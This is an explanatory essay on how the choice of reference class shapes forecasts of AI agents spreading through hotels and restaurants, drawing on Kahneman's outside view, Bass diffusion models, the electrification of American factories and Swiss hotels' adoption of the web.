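# Choosing a reference class for the spread of AI agents into hotels, restaurants and similar services

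## Reference classes and how the spread of a technology is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. A hotel's agent might move a booking to another week and refund the difference, and a restaurant's might take an order by phone and send it to the kitchen. A chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours is not an agent. Hotels and restaurants do a lot of multi-step work, which makes them a natural test case for ordinary service businesses. Informed people's estimates of when agents will be common there differ by decades.

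Much of the gap between forecasts comes from the choice of reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the present one to learn from. A forecaster who thinks first of electric power in factories has in mind a change that took about forty years. The internet reached hotels in far less time, and by some measures business use of AI has grown faster still since 2022. Other forecasters compare agents with enterprise software, the systems that join a firm's accounts, stock, staff and sales records, or with the voice AI that restaurant chains have tried at drive-throughs. A few reject comparisons with machines and say that an agent resembles a new worker.

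### The outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the theory behind this way of forecasting. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of information. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information, which forecasters now mostly call the base rate, is about how similar cases turned out, such as how novels usually sell. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and their plans go wrong as a result. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all of them is about 35%. Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long such projects usually take instead of listing what might go wrong. Kahneman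 later called this the outside view, and its opposite the inside view.

Kahneman's favourite illustration was an embarrassing experience from the 1970s, when he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. As he tells it in *Daniel Kahneman: Beware the 'inside view'*, a book excerpt in McKinsey Quarterly, the team had met every Friday for about a year when he asked each member to write down how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten, and he rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

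The team carried on. In an earlier account, reproduced in the web post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo add that the members were trained in the logic of forecasting, and that they stopped discussing Fox's figures although none of them disputed their relevance. The team finished the book eight years later, and no school ever used it. Fox had known the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his own guess until somebody asked. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the second forecast "surely a fluke". He claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

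Kahneman and Tversky turned the idea into a procedure. The forecaster picks a reference class, estimates the distribution of outcomes within it, makes an intuitive guess about the case at hand, and judges how well such guesses predict outcomes. The forecaster then moves the guess toward the class average, and moves it further when predictability is lower. Suppose an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. If the editor could correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. The range for the single case should be √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the class, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. At ρ = 0.4 that comes to 92%, so someone with modest insight into the details should give a range only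 slightly narrower than someone who knows only the class.

In 1977 nobody had tested the procedure systematically. The large trial came from transport. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reduced the method to three steps and named it reference class forecasting:

1. Find a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class.
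3. Place the new project in the distribution.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, worked with the consultancy Cowi to apply reference classes to cost overruns for the UK Department for Transport. Their class for roads held 172 finished projects. A planner who accepts a 50% chance of overrunning should add 15% to a road budget, and one who accepts only a 20% chance should add 32%. For rail, the additions are 40% and 57%. The first recorded use of these figures was in an October 2004 review of Edinburgh's second tram line. The promoter expected the line to cost about £320 million, including an allowance for optimism. The reviewers used no information about the Edinburgh project except its base cost of £255 million. Applying the rail additions gave a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance.

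### What the record shows about new technologies

The method seems to have worked in British transport. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined 107 major projects in the UK and the US and found that the average British overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the government made the method mandatory. The 38% figure needs some caution because it comes from an earlier Treasury study of large public procurement, as the government no longer held the old project records. Park also found that British projects beat their target rate of finishing within budget by 12%, while American projects, whose planners had not adopted the method, fell 17% short.

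Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found generally positive results, with exceptions. A long study of one Danish public megaproject, for instance, found no improvement in its estimates. Another of the reviewed studies found that the method outperformed other methods only where the past projects closely resembled the new one. A third, of 52 projects, found that matching on more properties made forecasts more accurate but left fewer past projects in the class, which made the results less reliable. An earlier review had found no statistically validated experiments on the method outside engineering.

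AI agents in hotels are a new technology, whereas most engineering projects, such as bridges, have many precedents. Advocates of reference class forecasting do recommend it for unusual projects, but they mean projects that are unusual locally. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reproduces the American Planning Association's endorsement of the method for "stadiums, museums, exhibit centers, and other local one-off projects". Even a town's first stadium has thousands of precedents elsewhere. Flyvbjerg defines "non-routine" in the same local sense. He concedes that the right class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that a forecaster who relies on precedent may miss outcomes that lie outside all of it. Kahneman and Tversky had gone further and called some problems "essentially unique", with little or no distributional information to use, such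 as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukemia.

To get around the difficulty, Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing a different quantity, since development projects in different technologies may have nothing in common in absolute cost but have quite comparable percentage overruns. A forecaster can also use newness itself as the reference class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes a Rand Corporation study of 44 pioneer chemical plants, which on average cost more than twice their first estimates. A year after start-up, about half were producing at less than 75% of design capacity. These plants had measurable problems in common even though each was new. For fusion power stations, which have no existing examples to study, some of the work that Cantarelli and colleagues review recommends a reference class of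 other projects with similar novelty and complexity.

The claim that AI agents are too new for any comparison also deserves some suspicion. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) found across 219 projects that the more unique managers believed their project to be, the worse it tended to perform. This is a correlation, and difficult projects may look more unique to the people who run them, but it is still a reason to search for precedents before giving up on finding any.

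The bigger gap is that almost all the evidence for reference class forecasting comes from projects with an owner, a budget and a planned opening date, such as tram lines. The spread of a technology through thousands of independent hotels has none of these. No comparable body of tests exists for forecasts of diffusion, so the method's good record with budgets only indirectly supports a forecast made by comparing AI agents with electric motors.

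### One case, many classes

Even a forecaster with perfect records would have to decide which of them to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, saw that a single event belongs to many classes with different frequencies and so has no single probability. He advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of the problem also affect the main rival accounts of probability.

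A family-owned hotel with 60 rooms belongs to several reference classes, including small firms, hospitality businesses, firms whose main source of guests is a national online booking platform, and firms in regions short of workers. Small firms might adopt new software slowly while firms short of workers adopt it quickly. Reichenbach would advise looking at small hospitality firms that are short of workers, but there may be no figures for them. The two broader rates do not determine the rate for this narrower class, which could lie between them or outside both.

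Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability depends on how someone has described the case. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because they had classified her as a woman with a particular gene mutation and looked up the rate. Doctors who classified her differently would have reached another number. On Höltgen's account, a set of probabilities is useful because it is calibrated, meaning that the predictions add up to the number of events that occur. A method that was well calibrated in the past can be expected to stay so only on cases that can be thought of as drawn from the same population.

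That condition is easy to satisfy for tomorrow's rain but hard to satisfy here. A 2025 paper in the philosophy of science, *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem when a forecaster makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A software vendor predicting which of 10,000 restaurants will buy next year is making many predictions and will soon find out how good its categories are. A forecast of when agents will be common in hospitality is an individual case, with only one outcome to check it against.

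### The dispute over the term "outside view"

When two people argue about such a case, each can choose a reference class that supports the date they already believed in. One may compare agents to electric motors and the other to smartphones, and no rule settles which comparison is right. Online, forecasters and bloggers who took up Kahneman's ideas call this reference class tennis.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, concluded that the term "outside view" was causing confusion because people used it for many different methods. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed the uses he had heard, which included reference class forecasting, extending a trend, deferring to expert surveys, adjusting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.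 He worried that people trusted the other methods because of experiments that supported only reference class forecasting. He did not reject any of the methods, but he asked people to name the one they were using, and to use "analogy" for a comparison that rests on few cases or loose similarity.

In the replies to Kokotajlo's post, one reviewer objected that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes to retire those words. The reviewer said that remembering to take the outside view had repeatedly improved real predictions, and that it was better to ask people what they meant by it. Another reader kept both terms because they distinguish reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms without implying that either is better. Kokotajlo agreed that the milder version was sensible but stood by the stronger one. The two sides disagree mostly about how people behave in conversation,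 and neither wants to stop using reference classes.

A participant in a related exchange proposed a useful test, which counts a comparison as an analogy if the case at hand differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. By this test, most comparisons for AI agents are analogies. Factory electrification is a single instance for someone asking how fast technologies spread, even though it involved many thousands of factories. A forecaster who has only electrification to go on has one speed rather than a distribution of speeds, and so cannot carry out the second of Flyvbjerg's steps.

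The sensible way to use several such analogies is to work out the date each implies and examine why the dates differ. This requires putting the analogies in a common form.

### The logistic curve and the Bass model

Adoption is the first use of a technology by a firm or person. Diffusion is its spread through a population over time, including the changes in work that make its use effective. Plotted against time, the share of adopters usually traces an S: slow at first, fast in the middle, slow again as few holdouts remain. The standard formula for the S is the logistic curve,

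F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where F is the share that has adopted by year t, m is the year in which the share reaches one half, and k is the growth rate. The formula is easier to read as a statement about odds. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters, F / (1 − F), multiplies by e^k every year. At 10% adoption the ratio is 1 to 9, and at 50% it is 1 to 1, so it has to grow ninefold. The climb from 10% to 50% therefore takes ln(9)/k years, or about 2.2/k. With k = 0.5 that is a little over four years. With k = 0.1 it is 22. Two people can agree on the formula and on today's level of adoption and still end up nearly two decades apart, because they took k from different histories.

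The logistic growth rate k can be estimated from a technology's own early years, but small survey errors change the result a lot. If a survey finds 5% of restaurants using agents and another finds 10% two years later, k is about 0.37 per year, and adoption would reach 50% about 5.9 years after the second survey. If the first survey had found 4%, it would take 4.5 years, and 7.9 years if it had found 6%. An error of one percentage point, which is ordinary in business surveys, moves the date by more than a year either way.

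The formula above also assumes that everyone eventually adopts. If only 60% of hotels ever will, the ratio of hotels that have adopted to those that will but haven't yet must grow 25-fold for adoption to rise from 10% to 50% of all hotels. That takes about 3.2/k years, nearly 50% longer than if all hotels eventually adopted. Early data are almost no help in estimating the ceiling.

The logistic curve assumes that there were always a few adopters to imitate, so it doesn't explain how adoption starts. The marketing scholar Frank Bass addressed this in 1969 with a model that has two parameters, p and q. The first is the chance per year that a firm adopts without the influence of other adopters, for example because of an advertisement, a salesman or curiosity. The second measures the influence of other adopters. In a given year, a firm that has not yet adopted does so with a chance of roughly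 p + qF, where F is the share of firms that already have. Among 1,000 hotels with p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, about ten adopt in the first year. Once 200 have the technology, each of the remaining 800 has a chance of about 9%, so about 72 adopt that year. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve with k equal to q.

The two parameters control different parts of the curve. With the values just given, adoption takes 4.2 years to reach 10% and another 4.9 to reach 50%. If p is a tenth as large, so that very few hotels will go first, adoption takes 9.5 years to reach 10% but only another 5.4 to reach 50%. A technology can therefore look like a failure for nearly a decade and then spread about as fast as one that caught on sooner.

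### Four choices behind every adoption figure

Before anyone fits a curve, someone has decided what to measure. Four decisions matter most, and published comparisons of technologies often leave them unstated.

The starting point is the choice with the widest range of options. A history can begin with the invention, the first commercial sale, or the year adoption passed 1% or 10%. For AI agents, the candidates include the early chatbots, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the first agent able to complete a booking without help. As the Bass example shows, the wait for 10% adoption can double while the climb afterwards barely changes, so a history that starts at the invention and one that starts at 10% measure different things. Measuring electricity from its invention and AI from 10% adoption will make AI look fast whether or not it is.

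Measured adoption also depends on whether one counts firms, workers or output. Suppose a town has 90 small hotels with 20 employees each and ten large ones with 200 each, and only the large hotels install an agent to answer guests' requests. By a count of firms, adoption is 10%. Employment-weighted adoption, the share of workers employed at adopting firms, is 2,000 out of 3,800, or 53%. Measuring by output would give a third number, the ten hotels' share of the town's room revenue. In an industry of many small firms and a few large chains, the gap between these measures can exceed ten years of growth in adoption.

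The level chosen to count as "adopted" shifts forecast dates by years. On a logistic curve with k at 0.2 per year, adoption that stands at 10% today reaches 25% in 5.5 years, 50% in 11 and 90% in 22. Two forecasters who agree on this curve will give dates more than 16 years apart if one takes "common" to mean a quarter of hotels and the other nearly all of them.

Finally, a survey can measure either whether a firm uses a technology at all or how much of its work the technology handles. Suppose the agents in the ten large hotels handle one guest request in ten, and that requests are spread across the town in proportion to staff. Then agents handle about 5% of the town's requests. The town's adoption rate in the same week is therefore 10%, 53% or 5%, depending on the measure. Depth of use generally lags behind first use because firms need to make complementary investments, such as redesigning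 the work, training staff and putting data in order, before they benefit from a technology. A hotel can buy a subscription in an afternoon, but before it lets an agent issue refunds, it has to connect the agent to the payment system and decide who is responsible for the agent's mistakes.

### The technologies that failed

Electric motors, the internet and enterprise software come to mind as comparisons because they spread. People rarely think of the Picturephone, a video telephone that AT&T sold to businesses from 1970 and gave up on within the decade. A list of past technologies drawn up from memory, or from the histories that scholars chose to write, leaves out most of those that stalled. This survivorship bias makes a forecast overconfident that a technology will spread, because a reference class made only of successes can show how long spreading takes but not how likely it is.

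Multiplying an estimate based only on successful technologies by the share of technologies that succeed corrects for the failures. If six in ten technologies of a certain kind ever become common, and half of those six do so within 15 years, a new one has a 30% chance of becoming common within 15 years, compared with 50% if only the successes are counted. Fox's answer to Kahneman was good because it included the teams that gave up. Since 40% of the teams never finished, half of all teams had finished only once five-sixths of the eventual finishers had, so the midpoint for all teams was close to the ten-year end of his range.

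Whether a technology counts as a failure also depends on how its spread is timed. Video calling spread on laptops and phones more than thirty years after the Picturephone. A historian could record this as a failure in the 1970s followed by a quick success, or as a single diffusion that took four decades. The same choice arises when a hotel chain tries an AI agent, drops it and buys a better one five years later.

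## Electric power in factories, 1880s to 1920s

Forecasters who expect AI agents to spread slowly cite the electrification of American factories more than any other case. Manufacturers began driving machines with electric motors in about 1883, but output per worker did not surge until the 1920s. The economist Paul David made this history famous with his 1990 essay "The Dynamo and the Computer", on why computers had done so little for measured productivity. David looked back to the turn of the century, twenty years after Edison's lamp, when only 3% of American homes had electric light and motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

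The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the same history to argue that AI will take decades to change the economy. Kishtainy (2025), in the IMF magazine essay *A New Industrial Revolution?*, expects AI to need new ways of working, as electricity did, but to bring gains sooner, because computers brought gains sooner than steam did.

### From one engine to many motors

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used the engineering journals of the time to reconstruct what happened inside the factories. In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use. A breakdown could stop work in one room if it was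 in a shaft, or in the whole factory if it was in the engine.

The first large motors replaced the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, which the engineering professor Francis Crocker visited in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. The mill gained cheap power from a dam upriver, but the looms stayed where they were and the weavers worked as before.

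In the 1890s some manufacturers sorted their machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft and its own motor, so that one department could stop while the others ran. General Electric's plant at Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in this way. The arrangement, known as group drive, typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving came to less than 1% of total cost. Group drive had other advantages, such as lower fire insurance premiums, since belts no longer had to pass through holes in the floors.

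The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. It usually cost more to install. Machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once, so a shared motor did not have to meet all their peaks together, but with unit drive each motor had to meet its own machine's peak. Unit drive therefore often required five to seven times as much total motor capacity. But manufacturers could take down the shafts and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been. Workshops became lighter and cleaner, and owners could extend a building without rehanging the shafting.

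In 1901 Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These estimates came from enthusiasts speaking at technical meetings and are probably too high, but even half that gain would have been worth far more than the savings on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the old system.

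### How fast electric power spread

The table below uses the horsepower and productivity figures from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), a longer version of the same study. The first column of figures is the share of power capacity driving machines in American factories that was electric.

| Year | Electric share of capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
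| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electricity already supplied half of factory power before productivity growth sped up. Output per hour rose 12% between 1909 and 1919, and 72% over the next ten years. Output per unit of capital fell for forty years before rising in the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) combines labor and capital and finds that manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth increased in 13 of 14 industry groups. The exception, transportation equipment, had already had a decade of exceptionally fast growth.

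On a logistic curve, electricity's share of factory power capacity grew at a rate k of about 0.14 per year from 1899 to 1929. Interpolation between census years puts the share at 10% in about 1903 and 50% in about 1918, a rise that took about 15 years. The usual figure of forty years is much longer because it includes the two decades after 1883, when the share was below 10%. Growth was fastest in the first decade of the century, with k near 0.19, and slowed to near 0.12 in each of the next two.

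Electricity's share of horsepower measures depth of use, so it isn't comparable to a survey of how many firms use AI at all. It also probably overstates electricity's role in the later years, because a factory that switched to unit drive bought several times as much motor capacity to do the same work.

No one counted how many factories had unit drive. Devine inferred from textbooks, technical debates and the design of machine tools that it became the most common form only after the First World War. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many uses. Factories therefore reorganised some years after they electrified their power, which fits the late rise in productivity.

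### Explanations for the delay

David and Wright mainly blame old factories for the delay. A mill with a sound steam engine and good shafting still made money, and replacing the mill did not pay. Owners often added motors to their existing equipment, but the full benefit of electric power required new buildings, which went up in large numbers in the investment boom of the 1920s. Devine likewise found that utilities had more success selling power to firms that were building new plants than to firms that already generated their own.

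Machines and the power supply also had to change. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products to unit drive. The share of factories' motor capacity that ran on electricity bought from utilities rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919, by which time utilities' rates had fallen substantially in real terms. David (2000) generalised from this history in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, arguing that a technology of such wide use needs new equipment, skills, regulations and forms of organisation, which typically take "decades, rather than years" to put in place.

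Some economic historians think this overstates how hard it was for users to adapt. Goldfarb (2005), in *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, studied the adoption of electric motors in urban transit, printing and papermaking from 1880 to 1930. For each industry, he compared adoption before and after a workable electric solution appeared. The long lags depended on the technical difficulty of the application, and electrification generally went quickly once a solution existed.

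Industries differed widely in when they adopted electric motors. Printers wanted clean, steady power that the pressman could control, and in 1889 printing and publishing firms held more than a quarter of the motor capacity in American manufacturing. In transit, Frank Sprague, who had built the first reliable motors of more than one horsepower, opened an electric streetcar system in Richmond, Virginia, in 1888, and within about fifteen years nearly all American street railways were electric. Papermaking was harder to electrify because the rollers of a paper machine must keep closely matched speeds or the sheet tears. If Goldfarb is right, the smooth national curve is partly an average of quick climbs that began at different dates, so its slope is a poor guide to how fast any one industry moved once it could.

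*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) puts more weight on the price of power. Early on, electricity could not be sent far cheaply, so factories near hydroelectric plants had a large advantage, especially in industries that used a lot of power. In census data on large urban counties from 1890 to 1940, the gap between these industries and others grew more in counties within 70 km of an early hydroelectric plant, and productivity was already pulling ahead by 1900. By 1920, being near a plant was associated with productivity growth about 10% faster in an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use than in one at the 25th. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the power-intensive industries were using more capital and had changed their mix of workers and occupations.

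When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, the familiar long lag reappeared. They interpret this to mean that gains came quickly wherever cheap power was available, but slowly nationwide because most places lacked it.

This contradicts David less than it first appears to, because David and Wright also give cheap utility power a leading part and attribute Britain's lateness to its lack of a grid. The remaining dispute is over how much of the delay came from old buildings and managers' habits once power was cheap. Fiszbein and colleagues show that factories could reorganise within a decade, but not that factories near the dams got the full benefit of unit drive that early, and the toolmakers' slow progress suggests that many did not.

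### Doubts about the surge of the 1920s

Another objection is that electricity may not have caused most of the productivity boom, or any of it. The economist Richard Langlois, in a 2023 book excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), notes that growth was spread across many sectors. He suggests that America's tolerance for creative destruction might explain it better than electrification or the car. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy*, re-estimated American productivity from 1899 to 1941. They found slower growth than earlier work had, and rejected the claim that four "great inventions", which economic historians usually take to include electricity, produced most of the growth.

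David and Wright had already conceded part of this, calling a narrowly technological explanation inadequate and giving equal attention to the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers had a new reason to use less labour just as the electrified factory gave them a way to do it. As evidence that electricity contributed to the boom, David and Wright found that industries that electrified more also had larger gains in output per unit of capital, and that this link strengthened during the 1920s.

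Evidence from individual factories also suggests that electrification raised productivity. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, collected records of North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926 and found that those that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not. Some of this difference may reflect good management rather than electricity, but the comparison does remove national influences such as immigration law, which affected both groups.

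Evidence from other countries is mixed. In Britain, manufacturing productivity grew by 0.6% a year before the First World War and by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, as the country built a national grid. David and Wright interpret this as a delayed version of the American pattern. They also cite research on Japan, which borrowed the technology and by 1930 had switched to electric power more fully than the United States.

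Ristuccia and Solomou disagree in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, which compares electricity use per factory worker in five countries and finds no general productivity boost. Across 108 British industries in the early 1930s, the link between electricity and output per worker was moderate at best. They also dispute that Britain caught up, since American workers used about three times as much electricity as European ones for most of the period. They suggest that electric power may have spread widely through British factories while each worker used little of it.

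The dispute affects a forecast of AI in two ways. First, the date at which electricity became the main source of factory power is well established, but the date and size of the payoff depended on wages, investment and the country. Second, people who quote David often claim more than he did. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the long version of his 1990 essay, he stresses that the change from one technological regime to the next is contingent and path-dependent, which does not support a fixed forty-year rule.

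### The fit with a hotel

A hotel might give its reservations line to an AI agent and change nothing else. It would then resemble the mill at Taftville, which replaced its source of power and left the looms where they were. The receptionist would still sit at the desk for the whole shift, since guests would still arrive there, and the housekeepers would still work from a list printed that morning. In a fuller redesign, agents might handle check-in and payment before guests arrive and reorder room cleaning as travel plans change, while the receptionist moves out from behind the desk. That would take trials, retraining and some failures, so hotels do face an obstacle similar to the one that layout posed in factories.

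The comparison with factories is weaker for a hotel, because a simple replacement is worth more there. Devine estimated that driving the machines accounted for less than a tenth of a factory's production cost, and probably nearer a twentieth. Replacing the engine could therefore never save much, and owners had to redesign the floor to see a large return. Labour is usually a hotel's largest operating cost, so an agent that takes over some hours of paid work can pay for itself before the hotel reorganises anything. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue more generally that a technology's adoption depends on its distinct benefit as well as the cost of adapting to it.

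Existing buildings and equipment are also a smaller obstacle for hotels than they were for factories. To get the full benefit of unit drive, a manufacturer might have had to abandon a multi-storey mill with decades of use left in it. A hotel can keep its guest rooms as they are and would mostly have to replace software and the habits built around it. New hotels will still have an advantage, because their managers can plan the staffing and the lobby around agents from the first day.

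Of the causes of delay in factories, the time managers needed to learn applies most fully to AI agents. Engineers were arguing for a separate motor on every tool in 1895, and the profession was still debating the idea thirty years later. But sellers can shorten this stage. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free, because customers did not get the productivity gains automatically. A software company that wants hotels to use its agents has the same incentive to help them.

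Hotels adopting AI agents do not face the heaviest obstacles that factories faced in electrifying. They do not have to wait for generating stations or run cables through their walls, and an agent sold by subscription needs little capital. A hotel with an internet connection is in roughly the position of a factory beside a dam, and Fiszbein and colleagues found early gains for such factories. Small size may also matter less. In Japan's weaving industry, where steam engines were too costly for small workshops, electric motors brought essentially the same higher rate of return in small factories as in large ones.

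Goldfarb's result suggests a different source of delay, the difficulty of each task. Taking a routine booking by phone may resemble printing, where the motor suited the job early. Settling a dispute with an angry guest over charges for a damaged room looks more like papermaking. A software agent cannot clean the room at all, and Kishtainy observes that AI would have to learn to poach eggs before it could take over the whole economy. A hotel may therefore use agents for bookings within a few years and still do most of its work by hand for much longer.

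### Electric light in hotels

Some famous hotels adopted electricity early. Prospect House, a resort in the Adirondack Mountains of New York, opened in 1882 with electric light in its bedrooms. The Savoy in London opened in 1889 with electric light and electric lifts. Both opened before electric motors provided 1% of American factory power.

Electric light was easier to adopt than unit drive because staff did not have to change their routines. A lamp did the same job as a gas flame without the soot or the open fire, and guests noticed the difference at once. A large hotel could also run its own generator, as many factories did, so it did not need to wait for a utility to reach its street.

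These two cases are showpieces, and luxury hotels had every reason to advertise a novelty, so they don't show how quickly ordinary inns adopted electric light. Only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1900, which shows that even a simple use could spread slowly where customers lacked money or a connection. The cases show only that the same technology, in the same decade, could spread quickly where it replaced one thing in a hotel and slowly where it required a new arrangement of work. An AI agent that answers the phone at night is more like the lamp, and one that runs the front office is more like unit drive.

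## The internet in hotels, 1990s to 2000s

Hotels adopted the web quickly. The earliest web addresses in the records of Swiss hotels date from December 1995, and by early 2004 about 77% of the country's hotels had one. A forecaster who compares AI agents with the web rather than with factory motors will therefore expect them to spread through hotels within a few years. Because the web comparison is drawn from hotels, it also already reflects the effects of small owners, seasonal trade and managers who have little time for software.

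The record of when hotels went online is unusually good because the registration of a domain name, a website's address, is dated, so researchers don't have to ask hoteliers. Miriam Scaglione and Roland Schegg, tourism researchers in the Swiss canton of Valais, and their Australian-based colleague Jamie Murphy used these dates to reconstruct the whole adoption curve for several kinds of business.

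### Fitted curves for hotels, guesthouses and restaurants

Scaglione and Murphy (2012), in *Modeling Internet Diffusion across Tourism Sectors*, fitted the Bass model to 13 datasets, ranging from international hotel chains to Swiss cable-car companies. The values of p (independent adoption) and q (imitation) are monthly. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the fitted values. One covers only the firms predicted ever to adopt, and the other covers all firms in the group.

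| Group | p | q | Share that ever adopts | Years from 10% to 50% of eventual adopters | Years from 10% to 50% of all firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swiss hotels, association members | 0.0028 | 0.0718 | 82% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Swiss hotels, non-members | 0.0029 | 0.0799 | 70% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Swiss guesthouses | 0 | 0.0521 | 90% | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Malaysian hotels | 0.0037 | 0.0364 | 60% | 3.5 | 6.0 |
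| International hotel chains | 0.0099 | 0.0376 | 83% | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Swiss restaurants | 0.0035 | 0.0392 | 9% | 3.4 | never |

Annual q is about 0.9 for Swiss hotels and 0.6 for guesthouses. Across all 13 datasets, the fitted curves take between 1.9 and 3.5 years to go from 10% to 50% of eventual adopters, compared with about 15 years for electricity's share of factory power. The web figures measure only first use, since a hotel counts as an adopter from the day it registers an address, even if its site has only a photograph and a phone number.

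Members of the Swiss Hotel Association registered domain names only slightly earlier than other hotels, with registrations peaking in June 1999 and December 1999 respectively. The difference in how many ever registered was larger, at 82% of members and 70% of other hotels. Guesthouse registrations did not peak until October 2003. *Investigating Domain Name Diffusion across Swiss Accommodation Enterprises* (2005) had already compared more than 2,100 domain names registered by small inns and guesthouses with those of hotels, and found significantly different patterns of adoption.

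The guesthouse figures are less reliable than the others. The data stop in December 2003, only two months after the estimated peak, so most of the upper half of the curve is a forecast. Even with eight years of monthly data, the ceiling remained uncertain. Its predicted value of 90% is higher than for any of the hotel groups, which is odd for the slowest adopters, and its standard error is about ten times as large as the one for all Swiss hotels.

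The ceiling on adoption matters most for restaurants. Scaglione and Murphy found 1,858 restaurant websites in a country with nearly 19,000 restaurants, and the fitted curve levelled off at about 9%. Adoption was quick among the restaurants that eventually got a website, with the same 3.4-year climb as in many other cases, but most restaurants still had no website of their own in 2008. Most of a restaurant's customers are nearby and can walk past or telephone, so it probably had less to gain from a website than a hotel, whose guests come from elsewhere. "Hospitality" is therefore too broad a reference class for some questions about agents.

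Hotel size and star rating also mattered, although the evidence on them is less precise than the curves. Hashim and Murphy, in *Branding on the web*, examined how 494 Malaysian hotels used domain names and found that larger, higher-category and affiliated hotels had gone further in using them, which they describe as in line with research in other countries. Scaglione (2022), in *The Diffusion of Information and Communication Technologies in the Tourism Sector*, analyses Swiss registrations by size, star category and association membership.

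### Imitation, and the trouble with early data

Swiss hotels mostly followed one another in going online. Among association members, q was about 26 times p, compared with about four times for international chains. A chain had roughly an 11% chance per year of going online without peer influence, and a Swiss hotel had about a 3% chance. Almost all the Swiss groups were highly sensitive to critical mass, meaning that few firms went online until enough others had.

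The Bass model assumes a fixed amount of variety in how inclined firms are to adopt. Scaglione and Murphy also fitted Albert Bemmaor's more flexible curve, which estimates that variety from the data. Its extra parameter equals 1 when the Bass assumption holds, falls toward zero when firms differ greatly, and becomes very large when they are nearly alike. The estimate was 1.27 for Swiss hotels as a whole, close to the standard model, and 0.35 for Malaysian hotels, indicating more variety. When hotels vary this much, the keen ones register early and the reluctant ones follow over many years, so a forecast based on the keen ones will be too optimistic about the rest.

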